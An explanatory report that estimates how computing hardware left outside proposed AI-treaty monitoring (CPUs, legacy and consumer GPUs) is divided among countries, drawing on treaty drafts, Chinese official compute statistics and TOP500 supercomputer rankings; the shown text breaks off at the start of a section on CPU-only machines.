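# How Computing Capacity Outside AI Accelerators Is Divided Among Countries

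## What counts as uncovered computing capacity, and in what units

Uncovered compute is computing hardware that a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) does not require states to register or monitor. Depending on the treaty, it can include the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in ordinary servers, supercomputers built from CPUs, personal computers, consumer graphics cards and legacy GPUs (older data-centre graphics processors such as Nvidia's V100).

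Uncovered computing capacity matters because several research groups have proposed treaties that would cap how much arithmetic anyone may use to train an AI model. To enforce the cap, states would track AI accelerators, which are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100. The amount of other hardware each state holds therefore affects how evenly the cap would constrain them.

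### Why the proposals track AI accelerators

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. They would prefer to base the limit on what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

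Enforcing a rule about operations requires something physical to inspect. Scher and colleagues choose AI chips because they are expensive and specialised, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, another key component. Inspectors can also distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip by its large memory and matrix-multiplication units. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, but still judge monitoring feasible.

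The points above concern what inspectors can track, not which chips can train a model. Any processor that multiplies and adds can do the arithmetic for training, though a CPU does it more slowly and uses more electricity per operation than an AI accelerator. CPUs are also sold to buyers of every kind, so the bottlenecks that make an H100 traceable are much less useful for tracking them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing or verifying AI agreements. It excludes CPUs and consumer GPUs and leaves to further research whether such chips could produce a violation. The exclusion supports one of the paper's conclusions, that monitoring declared sites is robust partly because it covers only accelerators and so avoids legacy and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten found export controls on non-AI chips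 in only one of the eight proposals, the MIRI draft. They also expect the boundary between accelerators and other chips to weaken, since faster hardware and training methods that need little bandwidth would let a given amount of computation run on consumer GPUs and scattered machines.

Four of the eight proposals limit the number of operations used in training, and their limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The limit is 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' proposal, 10^25 in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), and 10^27 in both *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). A stock of old servers that could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit many times over may be irrelevant under Aguirre's.

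### Thresholds and clusters in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is the most useful example because it has the lowest limits and the most explicit definitions. It restricts both training runs and hardware. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers) require approval and monitoring, and parties may not conduct or permit runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to prevent large modifications to models that predate the agreement.

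These limits are below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. They chose a low figure partly as a buffer against better algorithms, which by the estimate they cite cut the operations needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. If the parties lowered the ceiling at that pace, it would fall from 10^24 to roughly 10^23 FLOP after two years, and hardware too weak to reach the original limit could reach the new one. Scher and colleagues add that if such progress continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one of their reasons for wanting to restrict algorithm research as well.

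Each party must declare every "covered chip cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, 990 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, so the limit is 15,840 TFLOP/s. A revised text gives 989 and 15,824, a difference due to rounding. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory and rates one H100 as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware. That ratio fits a PC with a good graphics card, but an H100 is several hundred times as powerful as a desktop processor alone.

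In April 2026 a memory criterion was added to the one based on speed. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a cluster now also counts if its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is 1,280 GB. Forty 32 GB cards reach that figure whatever their speed, so the change brings in clusters of older cards that are too slow to meet the computation limit. It does not bring in CPU servers with ordinary memory. The earlier definition, based on computing capacity alone, still appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, on the companion website to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

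### Two readings of the cluster definition

Under the draft, a covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. A networked cluster means chips that share a site, have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between separate machines, or work on a task together over a network. The wording doesn't make clear whether a networked cluster has to consist of AI chips. If it does, a hall full of CPUs is uncovered compute, but if any chips qualify, the hall belongs on the register.

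The commentary supports the broad reading. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from non-AI chips, so they use the total capacity of a cluster instead. The agreement requires monitoring of any chips that could be configured to train or run AI and that exceed the limit. Their examples of covered clusters end with "every supercomputer", with no exception for machines built from CPUs. An appendix restates the definition in reverse order, as a networked cluster or any set of AI chips, so that "AI chips" no longer modifies "cluster". Article VII, on verifying how chips are used, also provides for treating clusters differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI, which would make sense for a weather-forecasting machine.

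The duties in the draft fit the narrow reading better. Article V requires parties to submit a register of the AI chips in each cluster, with type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. A CPU-only supercomputer would have no AI chips to list. Under the same article, parties are to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated non-AI hardware in declared facilities, which would be odd if entire data centres of non-AI hardware also had to be declared. MIRI's own summary refers simply to "clusters of AI chips".

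The definition of AI chips may also cover hardware designed for other purposes that owners "can effectively" repurpose, which might include CPUs. The precise definition depends on an annex that does not exist yet, so "effectively" has no settled meaning yet. The only firm limit is that AI chips must be "advanced computer chips", meaning those made on a 28-nanometre process or a finer one.

If an ordinary server performs 10 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, about 1,600 such servers in one building would exceed the limit. On the broad reading, many commercial data centres with no AI business would therefore have to register.

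| Hardware | Narrow reading: AI chips only | Broad reading: any networked cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Server CPUs in a data centre | Uncovered | Covered above the limit |
| CPU-based supercomputer | Uncovered | Covered above the limit |
| Legacy GPUs | Covered above the limit | Covered above the limit |
| Consumer graphics cards | Covered if grouped above the limit | Covered if grouped above the limit |
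| PCs without graphics cards | Uncovered | Uncovered until networked for a shared task above the limit |

Both columns list legacy GPUs as covered because the draft counts GPUs as AI chips without naming models. A treaty that worked from a list of current products could leave them out. On the broad reading, the status of personal computers depends on how people use them. A thousand uncovered office machines would become a covered cluster if someone linked them for a common task and their combined capacity passed the limit.

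Article VI, on production, bars parties from selling non-AI advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement without authorisation and tracking. Parties may trade freely with each other. The international body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, but not a CPU sold from one party to another. So even on the broad reading, an account of CPU capacity inside the agreement would depend heavily on states' declarations and outside estimates.

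### Operations, speeds and number formats

Training limits are given in FLOP, which measures an amount of computation, while the capacity of a machine or a country is given in FLOP/s, which measures speed. One exaflop per second (EFLOP/s) is 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,010 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. Chinese official documents write this unit as EFLOPS.

A speed figure is hard to interpret without its number format, because the same chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. Scientific simulation commonly needs 64-bit numbers (FP64), and TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, measures speed in that format. AI training can use much less precise numbers, typically 16-bit ones (FP16 or BF16). The gain from using shorter numbers varies from chip to chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 TFLOP/s in FP64 and 990 in FP16, nearly fifteen times as many. A CPU that can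 process four 16-bit numbers in place of each 64-bit number is four times as fast in 16-bit as in FP64. A CPU that has no 16-bit arithmetic must train in 32-bit numbers (FP32), which makes it twice as fast as in FP64.

FP64 and FP16 totals cannot be added directly, because 1 EFLOP/s of FP64 might be equivalent to 2, 4 or 15 EFLOP/s for training, depending on the chips. The figures for each type of machine must first be converted to a common format. If a government publishes a total without naming the format, the uncertainty can exceed a factor of ten.

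The MIRI draft measures capacity both in plain 16-bit speed and in Total Processing Performance, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit of sixteen H100s is 253,440. A CPU machine doing 64-bit arithmetic passes that limit at 253,440 ÷ 64 = 3,960 TFLOP/s, a quarter of the speed needed to pass the 16-bit limit. If its processors are less than four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 64-bit, the machine can exceed one limit but not the other. The formula also specifies "non-sparse" rates. Manufacturers often advertise speeds twice as high that hold only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros, so a total that mistakenly uses those speeds can be double the correct figure.

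### From a training limit to a machine

The link between a limit in FLOP and a machine in FLOP/s is one multiplication:

**training FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time in seconds**

Utilisation is the share of theoretical peak performance that a real training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Reaching the MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, takes a sustained 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s (0.032 EFLOP/s). At 30% utilisation, that requires a machine with a 16-bit peak of about 0.11 EFLOP/s, equivalent to 107 H100s and nearly seven times the size at which a cluster must register. The table applies the same calculation to other limits and to two existing models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that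 xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Limit or model | Training FLOP | Sustained for a year (EFLOP/s) | 16-bit peak at 30% utilisation (EFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10^22 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 1 |
| MIRI draft, prohibition | 10^24 | 0.032 | 0.11 | 107 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, prohibition | 10^25 | 0.32 | 1.1 | 1,070 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 2,100 |
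| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 16 | 53 | 53,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre, prohibition | 10^27 | 32 | 106 | 107,000 |

These figures vary considerably with the assumed utilisation and number format. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At 30% utilisation and 16 bits, the same chips would need 6.7 years to reach 10^24. The draft counts FLOP either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the total in the format used, whichever is higher, so a developer does not get a larger allowance by training in 8 bits.

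Thirty per cent utilisation is a reasonable figure for a large accelerator cluster. CPU machines on slow networks may do much worse, and halving the utilisation doubles the peak required. Too little memory or slow links between machines can also prevent a run that the chips are fast enough to do, although Scher and colleagues consider speed the most relevant measure of a chip. Using a national total also means assuming that all the machines could work on one model. Thousands of servers spread over hundreds of owners have a combined peak on paper, but there may be nobody who can use them as one machine. Totals in H100-equivalents are therefore best treated as upper limits.

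### Host, owner and user

A server can stand in Ireland, belong to an American company and run jobs for a customer in Brazil. Any division of computing capacity among countries has to assign the server to one of these countries, and sources differ on which. American cloud companies run large data centres in Europe, for example, so counting by owner rather than by location shifts capacity from the European Union to the United States.

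The MIRI draft uses more than one of these links. The host country must declare clusters, since each party is responsible for hardware within its jurisdiction. The draft's restrictions on research also apply to states other than the host. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third, and hold all three states responsible. Users from states outside the agreement could still rent AI chips located in states that are party to it, but those chips would be monitored. Tenants renting uncovered CPUs would not be subject to this monitoring.

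The evidence about who owns chips can also differ in quality from the evidence about where they are, even for the chips that researchers track most closely. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, places just 15% of the chips in an identified facility. Researchers can identify buyers from sales records and locations from building permits and electricity use, but a buyer and its chips may be in different countries.

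For a training limit, the host country has the strongest position because its government can requisition machines on its soil or cut their power, whoever owns them. A foreign owner can decide which jobs run only as long as the host allows it, and a user needs permission from both the host and the owner.

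## Governments' own totals of national computing power

China has the longest official series of national computing totals, produced by two bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, estimates capacity from equipment sales. Its parent, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, adds up the capacity of data centres. CAICT also estimates a world total and breaks it down by country, so its figures are the closest thing to an official international comparison.

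The United States publishes no single national figure for AI computing. Private companies own most American infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article published by The Star.

### Estimating capacity from server sales

CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) sets out the method. For general-purpose capacity, meaning ordinary servers that run on CPUs, it uses shipment figures from two American market-research firms, International Data Corporation (IDC) and Gartner:

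**general-purpose capacity = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × average FLOP/s of a server in that year)**

CAICT assumes a service life of six years, taken from asset-allocation standards. It calculates AI capacity in the same way, using shipments of accelerator chips before the 2022 edition and shipments of AI servers since. For supercomputers, it adds up the capacity of machines listed in the TOP500, China's HPC TOP100 and manufacturers' data. It expresses all three totals in FP32.

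Any error in the average performance assumed for each server would carry over in full to the total. In 2021 CAICT equated 1 EFLOPS with 250,000 mainstream dual-processor servers, or 4 TFLOP/s each. Dividing its later totals by the number of servers shipped gives an average of 4.8 TFLOP/s for 2021 and 6.4 for 2023. These are plausible speeds for CPU servers in FP32.

The six-year cut-off matters less. About 5.4 million Chinese servers dropped out of the calculation between 2021 and 2023 on reaching that age. Even at 4 TFLOP/s each, keeping them would have added only 22 EFLOPS, or about 15%, to the 2023 figure. Some servers stay in service for more than six years. Chinese data centres held more than 25 million servers at the end of 2023, according to official statistics, while six years of shipments came to about 23 million (21.9 million general-purpose servers and 1.14 million AI servers).

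CAICT leaves out personal computers, phones and other terminal devices, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The combined capacity of the omitted personal computers could be large. By CAICT's conversion, two million ordinary notebooks equal 1 EFLOPS, so 280 million would match all the general-purpose servers it counted in China for 2023.

Sales data are also a better guide to who bought a machine than to where it is. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a "blue book" that continues the white papers, attributes 91% of China's computing equipment, by capacity, to eastern provinces. Beijing leads because many internet, financial and technology companies there buy hardware, yet some of the country's largest data centres are in western provinces such as Gansu and Ningxia. Equipment can likewise be owned in one country and housed in another.

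### The series and the country shares

The first white paper put China's capacity in 2020 at 135 EFLOPS. For 2021, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* gives both the ministry's count of 140 EFLOPS in data centres and AI computing centres and CAICT's estimate of 202 EFLOPS for all the equipment sold. The table uses the equipment series, in EFLOPS at FP32.

| Year | China, total | General-purpose | AI | Supercomputers | World, total | World, general-purpose |
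|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 135 | 77 | 56 | 2 | 429 | 313 |
| 2021 | 202 | 95 | 104 | 3 | 615 | 369 |
| 2023 | 435 | 140 | 289 | 5 | 1,397 | 497 |

AI hardware made up 41% of China's total computing power in 2020 and 67% in 2023, and CAICT expected it to reach 80% by 2026. A treaty that registers accelerators would cover most of that total. The general-purpose columns are relevant to the computing power the treaty would not cover.

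CAICT's country shares show why the distinction matters.

| Year | US, total | China, total | Europe, total | Japan, total | Others, total | US, general-purpose | China, general-purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36% | 31% | 11% | 6% | 16% | 43% | 26% |
| 2021 | 34% | 33% | 14% | 5% | 14% | 37% | 26% |
| 2023 | 41% | 31% | 15% | 4% | 9% | 36% | 28% |

The American share of all computing rose by seven percentage points between 2021 and 2023 because of AI hardware, while the American share of general-purpose computing fell by one point. In general-purpose servers, the ratio between the two countries fell from about 1.7 to about 1.3 over the whole period.

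These shares are probably wrong by a few points in either direction. Multiplying the world totals by them gives an American general-purpose capacity of 135 EFLOPS in 2020, 137 in 2021 and 179 in 2023. That would mean American companies added almost nothing in 2021 and then 30% in two years, which is hard to believe. The 2020 figures for China are also slightly inconsistent, since 77 EFLOPS is 25% of the world total of 313, while the white paper gives 26%.

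China bought about 28% of the servers shipped worldwide in 2021 and held 26% of general-purpose capacity, so CAICT seems to assume that Chinese and foreign servers are about equally fast. If American cloud companies buy faster servers than the average customer, the method understates American capacity.

For 2023, CAICT gives general-purpose shares only for the United States and China. Assuming Europe, Japan and the remaining countries split the other 36% in the same proportions as they split the total, the world's 497 EFLOPS divides roughly as follows.

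| Country or region | Share of general-purpose capacity, 2023 | EFLOPS at FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36% | 179 |
| China | 28% | 140 |
| Europe | about 19% | about 96 |
| Japan | about 5% | about 26 |
| All others | about 12% | about 58 |

Only the first two rows rest on published shares. "Europe" may also be wider than the European Union and include Britain or Switzerland.

### Checking the general-purpose figure for China

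The ministry's totals allow a partial check because they are based on data centres rather than sales. The ministry counted 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) confirms that this figure is in FP32. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that AI computing made up 90 of the 280 EFLOPS, so about 190 came from ordinary servers and supercomputers.

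IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur found that general-purpose capacity in China grew by 20.6% in 2024, according to the journalist 谷 (Gu). Applying that growth to CAICT's 2023 figure of 140 EFLOPS would give a 2024 figure for comparison of 169 EFLOPS, or around 176 with supercomputers included. The two approaches differ by less than 10%.

The agreement is encouraging, but the two approaches are not fully independent, because CAICT works for the ministry and may have helped it choose the conversion factors. The figures also cover slightly different equipment. The sales data include office servers outside data centres, which a count of facilities misses, but exclude nine-year-old servers in data centres, which the count includes.

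Figures for Jiangsu, a wealthy coastal province, are consistent with this. The provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 88.29 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, of which 65.51 was AI computing. If both numbers use the same format, about 23 EFLOPS was non-AI computing, roughly a tenth of the non-AI total that the national estimates imply for that date.

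IDC (2025) forecasts that China's general-purpose capacity will grow by 18.8% a year between 2023 and 2028. At that rate, the 2024 figures would rise to about 200 to 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and 240 to 270 at the end of 2026. These extrapolations could be too high if spending shifts from ordinary servers to AI servers.

This stock can be compared with accelerators by estimating its training speed, which is one to two times its FP32 speed, depending on how well the CPUs handle 16-bit numbers. China's general-purpose capacity at the end of 2025 would then equal roughly 200,000 to 460,000 H100s. The ministry's figure for AI computing at the same date, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals about 1.6 million H100s. China's ordinary servers thus have between an eighth and just over a quarter of the peak speed of its AI hardware, before accounting for slower networks.

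### The ministry's move to AI computing at FP16

Starting in 2025, the ministry included only AI computing in its headline figures and measured it in 16-bit arithmetic. Both changes affect the following series.

| Date | What the figure covers | EFLOPS | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All data-centre capacity | 140 | Not stated |
| End of 2023 | All data-centre capacity | 230 | FP32 |
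| September 2024 (announced) | All data-centre capacity | 246 | Not stated |
| End of 2024 | All data-centre capacity | 280 | FP32 |
| June 2025 | AI computing only | 788 | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | AI computing only | 1,590 | Not stated, probably FP16 |
| March 2026 | AI computing only | 1,882 | FP16 |
| September 2026 | AI computing only | 2,592 | Not stated, probably FP16 |

The 246 figure comes from China Review News Agency's *我國算力總規模位居世界前列* (2024). Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) gives the format of the June 2025 figure, and the World Internet Conference (2026) gives the format of the March 2026 figure. China Daily (2026) quotes a vice-minister for the year-end figure. The most recent figure, which was up 146% in a year, comes from ITHome's report on an October press conference, *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026).

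Most of the near-tripling in China's capacity that the table shows for the first half of 2025 comes from a change of format. IDC and Inspur put AI computing at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, eight times the ministry's figure of 90 for the same year. The June 2025 figure of 788 continues the larger series.

Even official publications have mixed up the two formats. The Digital China Summit (2025) reported 748 EFLOPS of AI computing in the first quarter of 2025 and called it 35% of the national total. Taken together, these figures would give China 2,140 EFLOPS in total and almost 1,400 outside AI, seven times the ministry's non-AI figure from a few months earlier. The percentage almost certainly comes from the FP32 series.

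Even in FP32, the AI figures from CAICT and the ministry differ widely. CAICT's figure for 2023 was 289 EFLOPS, three times what the ministry reported a year later. An AI chip's FP32 speed can vary several times over depending on whether one counts its matrix units or only its ordinary arithmetic units. Ordinary servers don't have this ambiguity, which helps explain why the general-purpose figures agree much better. The two bodies also cover different sets of machines, which may contribute to the gap in the AI figures.

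The new AI totals are roughly in line with commercial estimates. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that IDC and Inspur expect 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, which implies about 1,370 for 2025. The ministry's 1,590 is 16% higher, and its September 2026 figure had already reached the forecast for the year. Inspur sells AI servers and CAICT's estimates use IDC's shipment data, so this comparison is more a check on consistency than independent verification.

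Some of the reported growth may come from better counting. The annual growth rate for September 2026 implies a total of about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, which would mean the total rose by half in the following three months. *《駐京專電》工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定* (黃, 2026) reports that the ministry still plans to extend automated monitoring of computing capacity to the whole country. As more facilities join the system, the total will rise even without new chips.

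The figures from 2025 onwards are of little direct use for estimating uncovered compute because they count only AI hardware, much of it in large facilities that would be obvious candidates for a treaty register. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, and that a deputy head of a Chinese industry research centre forecasts that AI will make up over 90% of the country's capacity by 2030. The end of 2024 is still the latest date in the series for which non-AI capacity can be calculated by subtraction.

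### The claim of a 6,000-fold gap

When the ministry announced the 1,882 EFLOPS figure in April 2026, The Star reported that it was more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power listed in TOP500, and that some experts suspected a "dark pool" of capacity. That ratio implies a combined speed of about 0.31 EFLOPS for China's listed machines.

The comparison sets 16-bit speeds against 64-bit ones. The same article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would shrink to between 120 and 230 at the TOP500's 64-bit standard, which reduces the gap to a factor of roughly 380 to 730. The lower estimate of 120 EFLOPS fits the H100, whose 16-bit speed is about fifteen times its 64-bit speed. Chips with even less 64-bit hardware would give a lower total.

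Much of the remaining gap comes from what each source counts. TOP500 covers individual supercomputers whose owners submit a result, while the ministry covers AI hardware in data centres generally. According to CAICT's figures for 2023, supercomputers supplied only about 2.4% of American capacity, so even the American national total was about forty times the country's supercomputer total when both are expressed in the same format. Chinese institutions have also stopped submitting their most advanced machines to TOP500.

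The ministry announced the capacity openly, and nearly all of it is hardware that a treaty on AI chips would cover, so the 6,000-fold figure is not evidence of a hidden reserve. The lower, converted range is also unsuitable for estimating training capacity, which depends on 16-bit speed.

### Russia and the European Union

CAICT's 2021 ranking can be used to set upper bounds on the shares of smaller holders. Russia came tenth in total capacity, behind the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Canada, Britain, France, South Korea and India. If CAICT counted Russia among the "others", who together held 16% of the world total, Russia had at most 4%, because Canada, South Korea and India were in the same group and each held at least as much. If CAICT counted Russia in Europe, which held 11%, Russia had less than 3%, because Germany, Britain and France each held at least as much.

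Russia had at most 17 EFLOPS of computing power in 2020, including its general-purpose servers, because it was counted among the "others" that together held 4% of the 429 EFLOPS total. Its actual capacity was probably well below that, since the group also included Brazil, Australia and many smaller countries. China's 77 EFLOPS of general-purpose capacity was at least four and a half times Russia's.

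Japan held 6%, or about 26 EFLOPS, and Germany ranked just behind it, so no member state of the European Union held more than Japan. Europe as a whole was the third-largest holder, with 11% in 2020 and 15% in 2023, but member states would have to act together to pool that capacity.

Supercomputer programmes cannot substitute for the missing national totals. CAICT describes a 2020 European proposal to spend €8 billion on supercomputing, but a budget does not show how many machines there are. Supercomputers also made up under 2% of world capacity in CAICT's 2023 figures, so a target for them would be little help in estimating the capacity of ordinary servers in a country's data centres.

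### Reasons to overstate or understate

A Chinese government plan set officials targets of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025 and a 35% share for AI computing, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At the end of 2024, the ministry reported 280 EFLOPS and a 32% share. Local governments also have their own reasons to report high figures. Tao describes encouragement from the central government to build ahead of demand, over 30 cities developing AI computing centres, and electricity subsidies of up to 50% in some provinces for large facilities that use domestic chips.

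Some of this capacity sees little use. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) notes that use varies widely among AI computing centres, and singles out those built by local governments and state investment platforms. Low use is no reason for a treaty to discount a machine, since an idle centre is easier to redirect to a prohibited training run than a busy one. But the national totals don't distinguish idle machines from any that exist only in local reports, which should be discounted.

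Only part of the country's computing power is accessible through a national sharing platform, which had gathered 362 EFLOPS by September 2026, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026). That is about 14% of the AI total for the same date, if both figures use FP16.

The case that CAICT overstates China's share is stronger for AI hardware than for servers. CAICT put the United States at 43% of world AI computing in 2023 and China at 33%. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates of about 70% and 15%, and the think tank RAND's view that the American lead in high-performance GPU clusters could be as much as tenfold. The difference may be partly due to the later date of those estimates and the pace of American investment. It may also be partly due to CAICT's method, which would overstate China's share if it assumed that Chinese AI servers had world-average chips, because American export controls were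 keeping the best chips out of China.

CAICT has nevertheless ranked the United States first in total computing in all three editions, and its 2024 blue book highlighted that the US lead had widened to ten points. A think tank that advises on industrial policy has some reason to emphasise a strong rival, since doing so supports the case for investment. Security concerns are also a reason not to disclose the most capable machines, and sales data may miss military or other systems that institutions build from their own chips.

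General-purpose servers attract much less of this pressure because they bring little prestige, export controls have focused on other chips, and the underlying shipment figures come from firms whose commercial customers rely on the data. If a treaty made large declared stocks subject to inspection, governments would gain by reporting less. Totals published before the treaty would then be a useful baseline for checking their declarations.

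## Supercomputer rankings and the machines they miss

Supercomputers make up less than 2% of world capacity, but they matter disproportionately to a limit on training because each one puts thousands of processors in a single hall, on a fast network and under one operator. Their speeds are also better documented than those of ordinary servers, because many owners run the same test and send the results to TOP500.

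### How TOP500 works

The ranking dates from 1993, and entry is voluntary. A machine whose owner submits nothing does not appear, however fast it is.

The test, High Performance Linpack, times the solution of a large set of linear equations in FP64. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, so:

**Linpack speed = ⅔ × n³ ÷ time in seconds**

The fastest machine on the November 2026 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 EFLOP/s. Its benchmark run solved a system of 37.6 million equations, according to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), which works out to 3.6 × 10^22 operations and about four and a half hours. A training run with that many operations would need approval under the MIRI draft.

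TOP500 publishes each machine's theoretical peak alongside its Linpack speed. LineShine reached 80% of its peak on Linpack, while two American machines, El Capitan and Aurora, reached 64% and 51%. The formula for training FLOP already applies utilisation, so using the Linpack speed instead of the peak would discount the machine twice.

Each entry counts toward the country where the machine is located. JUPITER Booster counts as German, for example, although it is part of EuroHPC, a joint European supercomputing programme. Some entries cover only part of a machine. South Korea's new HANGANG system has one entry for its accelerated part and another for its CPU part.

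### Systems and performance by country

The 500 machines on the November 2026 list have a combined Linpack speed of 19.57 EFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). That is 4.4% more than June's 18.73 EFLOP/s. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports 163 systems in the United States and 18 in China, which puts China seventh. The June list had 162 American systems, 44 Japanese, 41 German and 30 Chinese, with about 154 in Europe as a whole, including Britain, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

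The number of systems a country has is a poor measure of its computing capacity. In November 2019 China had 227 systems and the United States had 118, but the American machines were much larger and supplied 37.8% of the list's performance, according to CDRinfo.

National totals of supercomputer performance are harder to find than counts of machines. For *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, Balci (2026) used an AI agent to compile totals from the November 2025 list, but obtained complete ones only for the United States, Japan and Germany. The table below adds up the performance of only the largest machines in each country, so every total is a minimum. The figures come from the June results in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and from reports on the machines that were new in November.

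| Country | Largest listed machines | Combined Linpack speed (EFLOP/s) | Share of the November list |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora, Eagle, Lux | 4.96 | 25% |
| China | LineShine | 2.20 | 11% |
| Italy | HPC7, HPC6, Leonardo | 1.29 | 7% |
| Germany | JUPITER Booster, Capella | 1.02 | 5% |
| Japan | Fugaku, ABCI 3.0, CHIE-4 | 0.72 | 4% |
| Switzerland | Alps | 0.43 | 2% |
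| Finland | LUMI | 0.38 | 2% |
| South Korea | HANGANG | 0.34 | 2% |

The American minimum is well below the true figure because it leaves out the country's more than 150 other entries. American machines supplied about 48% of listed performance in mid-2025. Foreign machines have provided most of the growth since then, so the American share is now roughly 40%.

Six machines in Italy, Germany and Finland add up to 2.69 EFLOP/s, or nearly 14% of the list's total performance. Adding France, Spain and the other member states would raise the European Union's share further, so the EU holds more listed performance than China. But no single European government controls that capacity. The two largest Italian machines belong to the energy company Eni, while JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo belong to EuroHPC.

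Russia has a very small share of the list. Its largest entries are five clusters that the search company Yandex and the bank Sberbank listed between 2019 and 2021. Together they reached about 0.07 EFLOP/s, less than 0.4% of the current list's total performance. All five use Nvidia GPUs.

### Separating CPU-only machines from accelerated ones

Of the 500 machines on the November list, 291 have accelerators, including every machine in the table above except LineShine and Fugaku. In June, 107 of the accelerated machines used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 32 used AMD's Instinct chips. Another 62 used Nvidia's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. The fastest of these is Italy's Leonardo, at 0.24 EFLOP/s. A treaty that listed only current products might leave out Ampere machines.

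Machines with still older GPUs are leaving the top of the ranking. The two fastest in TOP500's *November 2019* (2019) were Summit and Sierra, both American machines built with V100s. At 0.149 EFLOP/s, Summit would still rank in the top 20, but its owner, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has since switched it off.

FP64 results understate how much faster accelerators are for AI. TOP500 also reports a mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, which solves the same kind of equations mostly in shorter number formats and then corrects the answer to full accuracy. CHIE-4, a Japanese system with Nvidia's B200 chips, is 24 times as fast on this benchmark as on Linpack, while Fugaku, which has no accelerators, is only 4.5 times as fast. CHIE-4 therefore reaches 3.3 EFLOP/s in mixed precision, compared with 2.0 for Fugaku, even though Fugaku is more than three times as fast in FP64.

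The other 209 machines on the November list run on CPUs alone. Three of them have known results that matter for the country split:

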